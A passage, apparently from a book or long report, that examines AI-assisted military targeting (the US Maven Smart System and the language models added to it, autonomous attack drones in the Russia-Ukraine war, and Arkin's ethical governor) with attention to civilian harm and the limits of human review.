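Better identification alone would have spared relatively few of the people who died in these homes. An officer called A. gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. If 100 such strikes killed everyone inside and 90 of them hit the right man, 90 of the 1,100 dead would be fighters, or about 8 per cent. If the program were always right, the share would be about 9 per cent.

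## The Maven Smart System and target nomination in the US military

The Maven Smart System is software that American forces use to combine sensor data, mark possible targets and pass target nominations to the people who approve attacks. Like Lavender, it is a decision-support system. Its best-documented task is recognising objects such as tanks and rocket launchers in images, whereas Lavender reportedly rated people by their resemblance to known militants.

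### From drone video to a shared map

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes analysts spending sixteen-hour days looking for small anomalies in video. Maven's engineers thought a program could search the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor.

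Even with software that recognised objects, analysts had to move between separate systems that could not exchange data. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, reports that some were comparing printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said people had spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, puts the data on one map. By 2024 US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources.

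A shared map might have helped the ground commander at Uruzgan see that the vehicles were driving away. But a shared map also spreads mistakes. If the software labels a bus as a troop carrier, everyone sees the same label, and their agreement can look like confirmation, much as two Patriot batteries seemed to confirm a missile that did not exist.

### One nomination

If the software identifies a truck in drone footage as a rocket launcher, it draws a yellow box around the truck on an analyst's screen. The analyst looks at the image and confirms or corrects the label, a step that CSIS calls quick and straightforward. The analyst can also open radar data, intercepted signals or documents about the same place without leaving the map.

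If he still thinks the truck is a launcher, the staff checks and the commander's decision follow, as described earlier. The public demonstrations that CSIS describes show little of this. In them, a user selects the marked target, then chooses a weapon from options that an algorithm proposes and ranks. CSIS mentions time to strike, distance and fuel as points of comparison. It says the map also shows where civilians live, but does not say whether expected civilian harm affects the ranking. The user then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

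Stanley said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving each detection from one to the next by hand. That was slow and made copying errors more likely, but it may also have meant that more people saw each target and could object.

Palantir is working to reduce the number of steps further. According to Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, company representatives said in May 2026 that parts of the process could be automated to the point where a person approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground used a phone or tablet to approve targeting information and pass it on.

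### Early results

The best-known accuracy figures became public in 2024 and come from early testing. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that Maven recognised tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In snow, Maven's rate fell to 30 per cent. Recognition software often does badly in conditions that differ from those in its training images. These rates do not show how often Maven mistook a tractor for a tank, which matters more to civilians than how many tanks it missed. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no newer accuracy figure.

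*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. The ultimate goal, according to the study as quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

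Some of the work that disappeared was surely drudgery. If Cukor's 97 per cent applied to the cell of 2,000, software that collected all the data would leave enough analysis for 60 people. The corps had 20, so human analysis would still have fallen by two-thirds. Cukor's figure is a rough remark about analysts in general, but it suggests the reduction in staff did not come from clerical work alone. The exercises also measured how much the team could do in a setting where a wrong target would not kill anyone.

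### Users and language models in 2026

Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, cites a senior Pentagon official who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had increased demand. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command uses Maven. The same article describes a March memo that gave the system stable funding as a "program of record", a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget.

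The software has also taken over other work. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). NATO (2026) announced that its own version had reached full technical operational capability in June. Many of these users probably do no targeting work.

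Training has struggled to keep up with Maven's deployment. The U.S. Army quotes the official in charge of its Maven training plan as saying that the system "is being fielded so fast" that instruction must come as quickly as possible. A hurried course could easily repeat the mistake made with the Patriot crews of 2003, who learned how to operate their system but not how it failed.

Palantir has added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to Maven. CSIS names Anthropic's Claude as the first model used this way. Users can question the system in ordinary language. A former Maven technology chief said such models can find patterns across thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. Just Security describes a sworn declaration from June 2026 in which the Pentagon's AI chief said that a government version of xAI's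 Grok had also contributed to Maven's workflows during the Iran war.

It is unclear which models Maven will rely on in future. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic challenged in court. The Pentagon also made agreements with other AI companies.

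An analyst can compare a yellow box with the truck inside it in a few seconds. A language model's written summary of 3,000 detections takes much longer to check, and the model may have invented facts or citations in it. The analyst has to open at least some of the underlying pictures and reports, which reduces the time the summary saves.

### Which strikes involved Maven

Officials have confirmed that Maven contributed to several campaigns, but much less is known about its role in particular strikes. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), an excerpt from a Bloomberg article, reports that the Army first struck a target located and identified by an AI program, a tank, less than four years earlier. It also cites Central Command's chief technology officer as the source for the early 2024 uses listed below. The other entries draw on Just Security, CSIS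 and Stanley's statements.

| Operation | Reported role of AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Raid that killed the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, 2019 | The military used Maven | Reported in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson |
| Yemen, the Red Sea, Iraq and Syria, early 2024 | Maven's algorithms located rocket launchers and vessels, and helped narrow down targets | Confirmed by a named official |
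| Capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, early 2026 | The military used Claude | Reported in the press |
| War with Iran, 2026 | Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days | Confirmed by Stanley |
| First days of the same war | Grok contributed to workflows behind attacks on 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Stated in the sworn declaration |
| School in Minab, Iran, 2026 | An AI error led to the strike | Not established |

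Just Security wrote in July 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed the strike on the elementary school in Minab to an AI error. According to the latest reporting at that time, commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. The Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation. No public evidence shows that Maven displayed the outdated information, though it may have.

The Pentagon has also not published an error rate for the 13,000 targets. A 1 per cent error rate would mean 130 wrong targets, and outsiders would have no list to check. Even some of the people responsible for oversight lacked basic facts, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

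### Outside the rules for weapons

Maven can be used without the Pentagon's special approval for autonomous weapons because a person selects each target, however many the system proposes. The law of war still applies to the attacks, but the approval process does not require anyone to show how well Maven recognises particular objects in particular conditions, such as a truck in snow.

The software still affects who is attacked before anyone makes a decision. Suppose 500 vehicles are on the roads in a district and the program marks 12. An analyst will spend his shift on those 12. He may notice that one is a school bus and remove it, but the other 11 are under suspicion because of the training pictures somebody chose and the threshold somebody set for drawing a yellow box. As with Lavender, a lower threshold would produce a longer list, though the engineer who sets it may never think of this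 as planning an attack.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill proposed in Congress in July that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years, except in missile defence. This requirement would make the check more independent, although much would depend on what counts as a non-AI source when software has already sorted most of the intelligence.

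Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that AI systems for using force make no more errors than trained people. Early Maven would have failed this test on tanks, if the test applied to decision support. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a broader set of rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes them as emphasising human judgement while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Just Security finds that the Senate proposals do not specify how much time and information a reviewer needs.

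### How volume shortens the check

Faster software can give reviewers more time or less, depending on how many extra nominations it brings. In a hypothetical case, ten reviewers each work ten hours a day and together handle 50 nominations. They spend two hours on each nomination, 90 minutes collecting data and 30 minutes checking whether the target is right. Software that took over all the collecting would free 90 minutes per nomination.

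| Nominations a day | Collecting data for each | Checking each |
|---|---|---|
| 50, without software | 90 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 50, with software | None | 2 hours |
| 200, with software | None | 30 minutes |
| 500, with software | None | 12 minutes |
| 1,000, with software | None | 6 minutes |

The hypothetical team can take on four times as many targets and still check each one just as carefully. At ten times as many, each check falls to 12 minutes, and the army would need 25 reviewers to restore the half hour. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. This example shows how that could be true, but only if commanders limit nominations or hire more reviewers.

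Software also cannot shorten some checks, such as reaching an informant by telephone or having a lawyer read the file. It could have nominated Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul in a second, but the days of surveillance that might have cleared him would have taken just as long.

A long queue also puts pressure on reviewers to work quickly, because everyone can see that a reviewer was too slow if a launcher drives off while its file waits, whereas a reviewer who wrongly approves a farmer's truck may never find out. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argues that people who must approve a thousand recommendations in a day "are not deliberating — they are rubber-stamping".

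The figures from Iran do not prove that this happened there. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once, and planners can approve a fixed building well before a war begins. The building's use may change after approval, however, so targets prepared in advance need another check shortly before the strike, when the staff are busiest.

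Stanley told Congress that Maven had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. Neither figure measures the time spent verifying a target. A commander with 500 files waiting has a weak case for saying that a longer check was not legally "feasible" if his own headquarters created the queue and the targets could have waited.

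### The hearing in Washington

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on these questions on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told members human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), a June briefing for United Nations talks, had already warned that armed forces were bringing AI into decisions about whom to attack and how to weigh harm to civilians.

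The list included no serving military official, so the military's case comes from statements made elsewhere. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage a target. He said AI tools sift data so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Six days after the hearing, Stanley said much the same at a defence conference and cited the 13,000 targets as a success.

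Cooper's statement does not answer the witnesses' objection that a person might approve a target without being able to tell whether it was the right one. This could happen even if machines were not making the final decision. As with the IDF, figures on how many nominations were rejected and how long people spent checking them would help to settle the question.

### British plans

Britain's 2025 defence review promised a comparable network, a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces by 2027. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, wording that leaves the same gap as the American rules.

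In *Autonomous military targeting*, published in November by the British charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties under Britain's plans. He also criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without a record of the civilians killed before and after the new network's introduction, the ministry could not tell whether faster targeting had led to more mistakes.

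## Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack without an operator

At Uruzgan and in Kabul, people watched the target on video until the weapons struck. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot before the drone reaches its target, so both armies now use drones that can finish the flight alone. The pilot has usually already picked the target, but in one reported test and one strike on a city, people left some or all of that choice to the drone.

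### Why drones lose their pilots

A pilot steers a first-person-view (FPV) drone into its target by watching video from its camera. Jammers fill the radio frequencies with noise, which can drown out both the video and the pilot's commands. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months from late 2024, found the drones "highly susceptible" to jamming. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) says terminal guidance, which lets a drone finish its attack without an operator, has since largely solved this problem.

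With terminal guidance, the pilot finds a target on the video and selects it. Software then steers the drone toward it, even if the signal fails. The pilot still decides whether the object is a lawful target, whether civilians are too close and whether to attack now. Because a person has selected the target, the drone counts as a semi-autonomous weapon.

Losing the link still matters. Suppose a pilot selects an army lorry on a village road and the signal fails ten seconds before impact. In that time, the lorry may pull up beside a bus, or the software may confuse it with a similar lorry in the next lane. Without video, the pilot can't respond by steering the drone into a field, and he may never learn what it hit.

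A drone that finishes an attack on its own, seconds after its pilot identified the target, may be safer for civilians than an artillery shell. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, and often has not seen the target. The drone is also safer than a jammed drone without terminal guidance, which may come down anywhere. But a drone whose pilot can see and steer until impact protects civilians better than any of these, provided the pilot wants to spare them.

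### How common it is in 2026

There seems to be no published figure for the share of attacks that drones finish without an operator. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says that drones account for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure covers all drones, including those that pilots steer all the way.

Ukraine's Hornet drone can fly more than 200 kilometres. In September 2026 a defence source told Janes that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in three months, and that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting. If each drone counts as one strike, that is over 5,000 AI-guided strikes, or more than 50 a day. The figure depends on one anonymous source, but it is consistent with Axe's account, in which AI targeting spread to short-range FPVs in 2025 and to mid-range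 drones in 2026. Ukrainian industry makes millions of FPVs a year, so if one in ten had terminal guidance, that would be hundreds of thousands of guided FPVs a year.

Russia has moved in the same direction. In October 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, said intercepted footage showed automatic lock-on in the Molniya, a fixed-wing attack drone (Kohanets, *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*). By September 2026 he was saying that Russia had put AI on the Molniya, its cheapest drone, along the entire front line (Gwara Media, *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, 2026). Beskrestnov advises the Ukrainian government and was arguing that Ukraine had fallen behind, so he had a reason to stress Russian progress.

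None of these figures separates drones that pursue a target chosen by an operator from drones that find their own. A Janes reference work describes the Hornet as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but the defence source's figures don't show whether the operator or the drone chose the target in each strike. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, says armies had until then used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target. So most of these attacks were probably semi-autonomous, though outsiders can't check this.

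The same uncertainty applies to the most recent reports. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. But "autonomous guidance" can also mean navigating without satellites, so the phrase does not establish that any drone over Kyiv selected its own target.

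### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, that drones had killed Russian soldiers with no human involvement after launch. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the reported killings in a test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

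According to Kokhanovskyy, whose account appears in InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), the drones flew to the front line and then entered what he called "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) puts the number of drones at ten. Nobody could watch or stop them because, as Kokhanovskyy says in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, "There is no connection to the drone at all." Piloted drones later flew over the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers.

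This account comes from the manufacturer, which benefits if people believe its drones work. The conclusion that the drones killed the soldiers is also an inference, because nobody saw the attacks and other weapons were killing soldiers in the same place. Small Wars Journal qualifies the claim with "if confirmed", while Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a legal scholar, treats it as settled that the drones killed at least two combatants, which is more confidence than the evidence supports.

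A Ukrainian commander quoted in the same coverage said that his drone pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions, and that the military takes great care to prevent civilian deaths. His statement is compatible with Kokhanovskyy's, who said his company ran the test only once, and it suggests that the test may not be typical of how Ukraine fights.

If the account is true, the people who launched the drones chose a place and time but no target. They might have known that no civilians remained in that stretch of the front, which would have removed the greatest danger, but they had no way to know whether a drone would find a soldier lying wounded or surrendering. The law protects such soldiers, and a drone set to attack everything it finds would attack them anyway. InternetUA's report also mentions the risk to the attackers' own troops.

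The test showed little about how well the drones worked, because two bodies don't show what the rest of the ten drones attacked or whether any of them passed over a target they should have recognised. In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, craigssmith points out that the technical step was small. Drones he had examined three months earlier could already navigate, continue under jamming and complete a strike once a person had chosen the target, so the test apparently removed only the person's choice of target.

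### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the morning of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian-held city in the south-east. By evening the emergency services had counted two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy (Шподарева, 2026, *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*). A third person died later. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

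The New York Times published its investigation seven weeks later, drawing on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that struck the city. In their reconstruction, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. There, its software was to find a type of object that its developers had trained it to recognise, which investigators believe was the station's propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building near the station. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), it hit a wall and exploded short of its target, scattering fragments. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that civilians were sheltering nearby.

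Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Beskrestnov says Russian forces used another AI-driven model against petrol stations in Kharkiv that month. УНН's *Армія рф атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) reports that a drone hit another Zaporizhzhia petrol station three days after the deaths and killed one person. However each drone was guided, the repeated strikes suggest that Russian commanders had decided to attack petrol stations.

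### What the wreckage showed

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals, and the group of about six sent no radio signals | Nobody was steering or watching at the end | Whether someone had fixed the exact target before launch |
| They carried small computers | The drones could process pictures on board | Whether they used the pictures to choose targets or only to navigate |
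| One computer held images of the terrain | The drone could keep to its route without satellites | How it chose a target |
| The code showed kinds of object to recognise and attack | The drone could pick out an object of a given kind | Which object, if any, it had picked that morning |

The missing antennas are strong evidence that no pilot was involved at the end of the attack. The claim that the drone chose its own target depends mainly on the code, which the public knows about only from Ukrainian specialists, whose country is at war with Russia. Ukrainian officials let the Times reporters photograph the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, but Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

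Accounts also differ slightly on where the data came from. According to Meduza, officials said the readable computer came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, says investigators read data from drones that had not exploded. If the Norwegian report is right, the data show what drones of this type could do, and investigators inferred that the one that hit the wall carried a similar program. That inference is reasonable for drones launched in the same campaign, but it is weaker evidence than a record of the flight itself.

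Whether the drone was fully autonomous, as several headlines call it, depends on what the operators told it to attack. If they selected this petrol station and the software only chose which part of it to hit, one could argue that a person had selected the target. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it recognised along the way, it was choosing its own targets within a type, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Beskrestnov gives an example of this second case in the Gwara Media report, where someone tells a drone to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it sees. The published evidence doesn't fully settle which case describes the Zaporizhzhia attack.

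| | Terminal guidance | Zaporizhzhia strike | Bakhmut test, by the maker's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people chose | A particular object on live video | A particular petrol station and, apparently, a type of object | An area |
| What they left to the drone | The last stretch of flight | Finding the object | Finding and choosing every target |
| Last human look at the target | Usually shortly before impact | Before launch, if at all | None |
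| Chance to cancel after launch | Until the link fails | None | None |

### Three deaths without a mistaken identity

Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii died in Zaporizhzhia because an explosive drone flew into a wall near them. The software was searching for tanks and may have recognised tanks correctly. No machine is reported to have identified any of the three people as a target. The case therefore seems different from that of the Patriot, whose computer classified an aircraft as a missile in 2003, and that of Lavender, which reportedly marked civilians as militants.

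Better recognition would therefore probably not have saved them. Even if the software had found every propane tank in a test of 10,000 pictures, with no false alarms, engineers would not have learned from the test whether the drone could get round a building or who might be standing behind it. An error rate for target recognition measures only one of the ways a weapon can kill the wrong people.

Better flying might not have saved the victims either. If the drone had cleared the building, it would presumably have exploded against propane tanks at a city petrol station, with people nearby. The attack might then have killed more people, and its planners could have recorded it as a success.

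According to Tu.no, Serhii Minaiev, who heads air defence in Zaporizhzhia, told the Times that machines are now deciding to attack. That fairly describes the Bakhmut test, if it happened as Kokhanovskyy says. In Zaporizhzhia, though, people had decided to send a bomb to a petrol station before any software looked for a tank. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes that attack more accurately when he writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", although they had apparently selected a place as well. One of the issues behind the draft United Nations rules is who should answer for such deaths.

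### Checks before launch and checks over a link

The people who sent the drone could have asked most of the important questions before it took off.

| Question | What people could have known before launch | What a live link would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Was the station a lawful target? | Whether the army used it, if they had intelligence | Sight of any military vehicles there at the time |
| Would civilians be there? | That a city petrol station is likely to have customers in the morning | Sight of the people who were actually there |
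| How much harm might the explosion do? | An estimate that included the propane | A chance to adjust it to the people in view |
| Could the drone reach the tanks? | The position of nearby buildings | A pilot who could steer round the building or away from it |
| Could someone stop the attack? | Only by not launching the drone | Yes, until the last moments |

The best chance to prevent the deaths came when Russian planners decided whether to attack the station. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, so they needed grounds for treating it as a military objective. They may have believed that Ukrainian forces fuelled vehicles there, but no published account gives evidence of this. If they had no such information, the attack was already unlawful when the drone was launched, with or without a camera link.

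Even if the petrol station was a lawful target, the planners had to weigh the expected civilian harm. They could have known without live video that customers would be there in the morning. They could have chosen an hour when it was shut, if there was one, or a weapon that someone could divert in flight. They could also have studied the surrounding buildings and rejected a route that the drone might fail to follow.

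Only a live link could have let an operator respond to what happened in the last moments. A pilot watching the video might have seen people near the building, noticed that the drone was heading for the wall and, if he was willing to spare them, turned it away. An operator who had accepted the deaths of customers when he chose the target might instead have steered round the building and hit the tanks.

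Checks before launch also go out of date. Suppose a remote fuel store is empty when last checked and visitors arrive at random, on average one every ten minutes. The chance that nobody has arrived after *t* minutes is *e* to the power of −*t*/10. The chance that someone has arrived is therefore less than 2 per cent after ten seconds and 95 per cent after half an hour. A pilot who selects a target just before losing the signal is relying on a recent check, but the planner of a half-hour flight without a link is relying on one that is probably out of date.

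That planner has to assume that people will be there, and pilots who expect jamming can't count on turning the drone away later. US policy has its own rules for weapons that lose communications.

### The case for flying without a link

Armies have good reasons to want drones that work under jamming. A unit that loses its drones to jamming may have to send soldiers closer to the enemy, or fire many shells at a target that one accurate drone could destroy. Axe reports that since the spring of 2026, mid-range drones with AI targeting have relentlessly struck Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the contested zone. Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion, and giving up such weapons would also lead to deaths.

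Beskrestnov expects jamming to cover all of Russia eventually, as it already does Ukraine. Satellite navigation would then stop working there, and long-range drones would need another way to find their targets. He thinks Russia's Shahed long-range attack drones will also use AI to identify targets sooner or later.

These arguments support automatic steering better than automatic target selection. If a pilot can see a lorry before the signal fails, he can select it, and the software only has to steer the drone to it. If the target is a bridge or an ammunition depot far behind the front, planners can choose it beforehand, and the software only has to navigate there.

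Software has to choose the target only when nobody can see it during the flight and nobody knew exactly where it would be before launch, as with a moving convoy or soldiers in a wood. A commander may badly want to hit such targets, and a drone that waits for a pilot's approval it can't receive will miss the chance. But moving targets are among the hardest to verify in advance, since an army lorry can carry shells one day and evacuees the next. Letting the drone choose is therefore most useful militarily in many of the cases where the missing human check matters most.

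As with other autonomous weapons, the danger also depends on where the drone is used. In a city, a drone that looks for fuel tanks may find them beside shops and homes. Commanders can reduce the risk by limiting the area, the length of the flight and the kinds of object the drone may attack, but three people died in Zaporizhzhia even though the operators had apparently set some limits of this kind.

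Losing the link also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Castellanos-Jankiewicz somewhat overstates the difficulty in arguing that on jammed missions behind enemy lines nobody can establish what a drone saw or attacked, even afterwards. Another drone can photograph the damage, and investigators can examine wreckage, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. But those investigators were on the side that was attacked. The army that launched the drone had no video of its own from the last stretch of the flight, and would need another source to learn that the drone had missed the tanks and killed three people.

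Ukraine may soon face the same difficulty. Fedorov said in July 2026 that its forces were testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. As of late August, there were no reports of deaths from those attacks, according to Meduza. If one of the drones killed a civilian there, Ukraine would probably have to learn of it from residents or the Russian authorities.

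## Arkin's ethical governor and legal rules built into a weapon

A drone that has lost contact with its operator can follow the law only through limits people set before launch. Between 2007 and 2012, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to work out how software could implement such limits. His proposal is the most detailed early attempt to turn the law of war into engineering requirements for a machine that uses force.

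According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin took the idea to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. His team surveyed soldiers, roboticists and policymakers in the first year, designed the system in the second and built a prototype in the third. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that researchers generally credit the team with the first program of this kind.

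The three most relevant parts of the design are an "ethical governor", which blocks attacks that break the rules; an "ethical adaptor", which takes weapons away from the machine after unexpected harm; and a "responsibility advisor", which records who agreed to the mission.

### When the governor allows force

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the governor as a component added between the software that proposes an action and the machinery that carries it out. They named it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. The control software may propose attacking every enemy it recognises, but the governor allows only those attacks that satisfy its rules.

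Some of these rules are prohibitions, which come from the law of war or the rules of engagement. Others are obligations, which come from the orders for a particular mission and name what the machine must attack, such as enemy convoys in a certain area. Write *D* for "the system has identified the target with enough certainty", *F* for each prohibition the attack would break, *O* for each obligation that requires it, and *P* for "the expected civilian harm is proportionate". The governor allows force only if

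*D* and not (*F*₁ or *F*₂ or …) and (*O*₁ or *O*₂ or …) and *P*.

The governor blocks any attack that violates even one prohibition, however many obligations require it. It also blocks an attack that violates no prohibition if no obligation requires it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) write in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that "permissibility alone is inadequate". This requirement makes the design stricter than the law of war, which lets soldiers attack a lawful target without a specific order.

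In an interview with Robohub, Arkin said the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". One of the team's rules shows that translating written rules into logic is harder than that. Its written description prohibits attacks on cultural property, such as religious buildings, but its logical form forbids attacking an identified target *near* a cultural landmark. The coded rule therefore protects people standing beside a shrine, which the written one does not, and somebody had to decide what distance counts as near.

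If a programmer leaves out an obligation, the weapon does not fire, but if he leaves out a prohibition, or a hospital is missing from the map, the governor detects no violation and may allow the attack.

### Fighters at a funeral

The team tested the governor in a computer simulation. In one scenario, a drone flies a set route with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside marked areas. It finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery inside one of these areas, and the control software proposes an attack.

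The governor turns the incoming data into short statements: the drone has identified the target, the target is in a permitted area, and the target is near a cultural landmark. It then checks these statements against the prohibitions. Because the attack would break the prohibition on landmarks, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason so that the human commander can be told.

The simulation showed that the governor could correctly apply a rule to facts it was given, namely that the people were enemy fighters and the place was a protected cemetery. At a real funeral, some of the mourners would probably be relatives or neighbours, and distinguishing them from the fighters would be most of the task.

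The scenario is loosely based on an event the Associated Press reported in September 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. Because the people involved held back without a governor, the simulation shows that the software can match one restrained human decision, but not that it would prevent a bad one.

### Guilt as a number

After the machine fires, the adaptor compares the harm the governor predicted with the harm that sensors or people report. If the result is clearly worse than predicted, or if operators criticise the attack, the adaptor raises a number the team calls "guilt". As the number passes a series of thresholds, the adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first and then the others, until the machine can only observe. The number can't fall during the mission unless an operator overrides it.

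In the published example, a simulated helicopter attacks an enemy unit after predicting no civilian harm. Ground troops then find two dead civilians, and the helicopter detects a badly damaged building. The adaptor calculates

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

Each death counts for 1 point. Underestimating the civilian deaths adds 50 points, and underestimating the damage adds 25. The multiplier of 0.75 reflects a mission of medium importance. After the first attack, the helicopter loses its most powerful weapons. More civilians die in the second attack, which brings the total to the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables all the remaining weapons.

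Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that they chose these numbers arbitrarily. Of the 77 points inside the brackets, 75 come from the wrong prediction and only two from the deaths. If the governor had predicted the two deaths and classified them as acceptable, they would have added 1.5 points. At that rate, the helicopter could kill 133 civilians before the adaptor disarmed it. The multiplier also falls as a mission becomes more important, so the same deaths add fewer points.

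The adaptor also needs information that something went wrong. In the simulation, troops were nearby to count the dead. A drone like the one that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would have had nobody to supply that information. The officers behind the Kabul strike at first took the explosion as proof that they had been right.

### A name typed on a screen

The responsibility advisor is Arkin's answer to the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous robot. Before a mission, the operator logs in, gives the date of his last training and picks a mission that a commander has already approved. He then reads and accepts each obligation, along with related cases from the news. After that, he sees any prohibitions that have changed since his training and types his name to accept responsibility.

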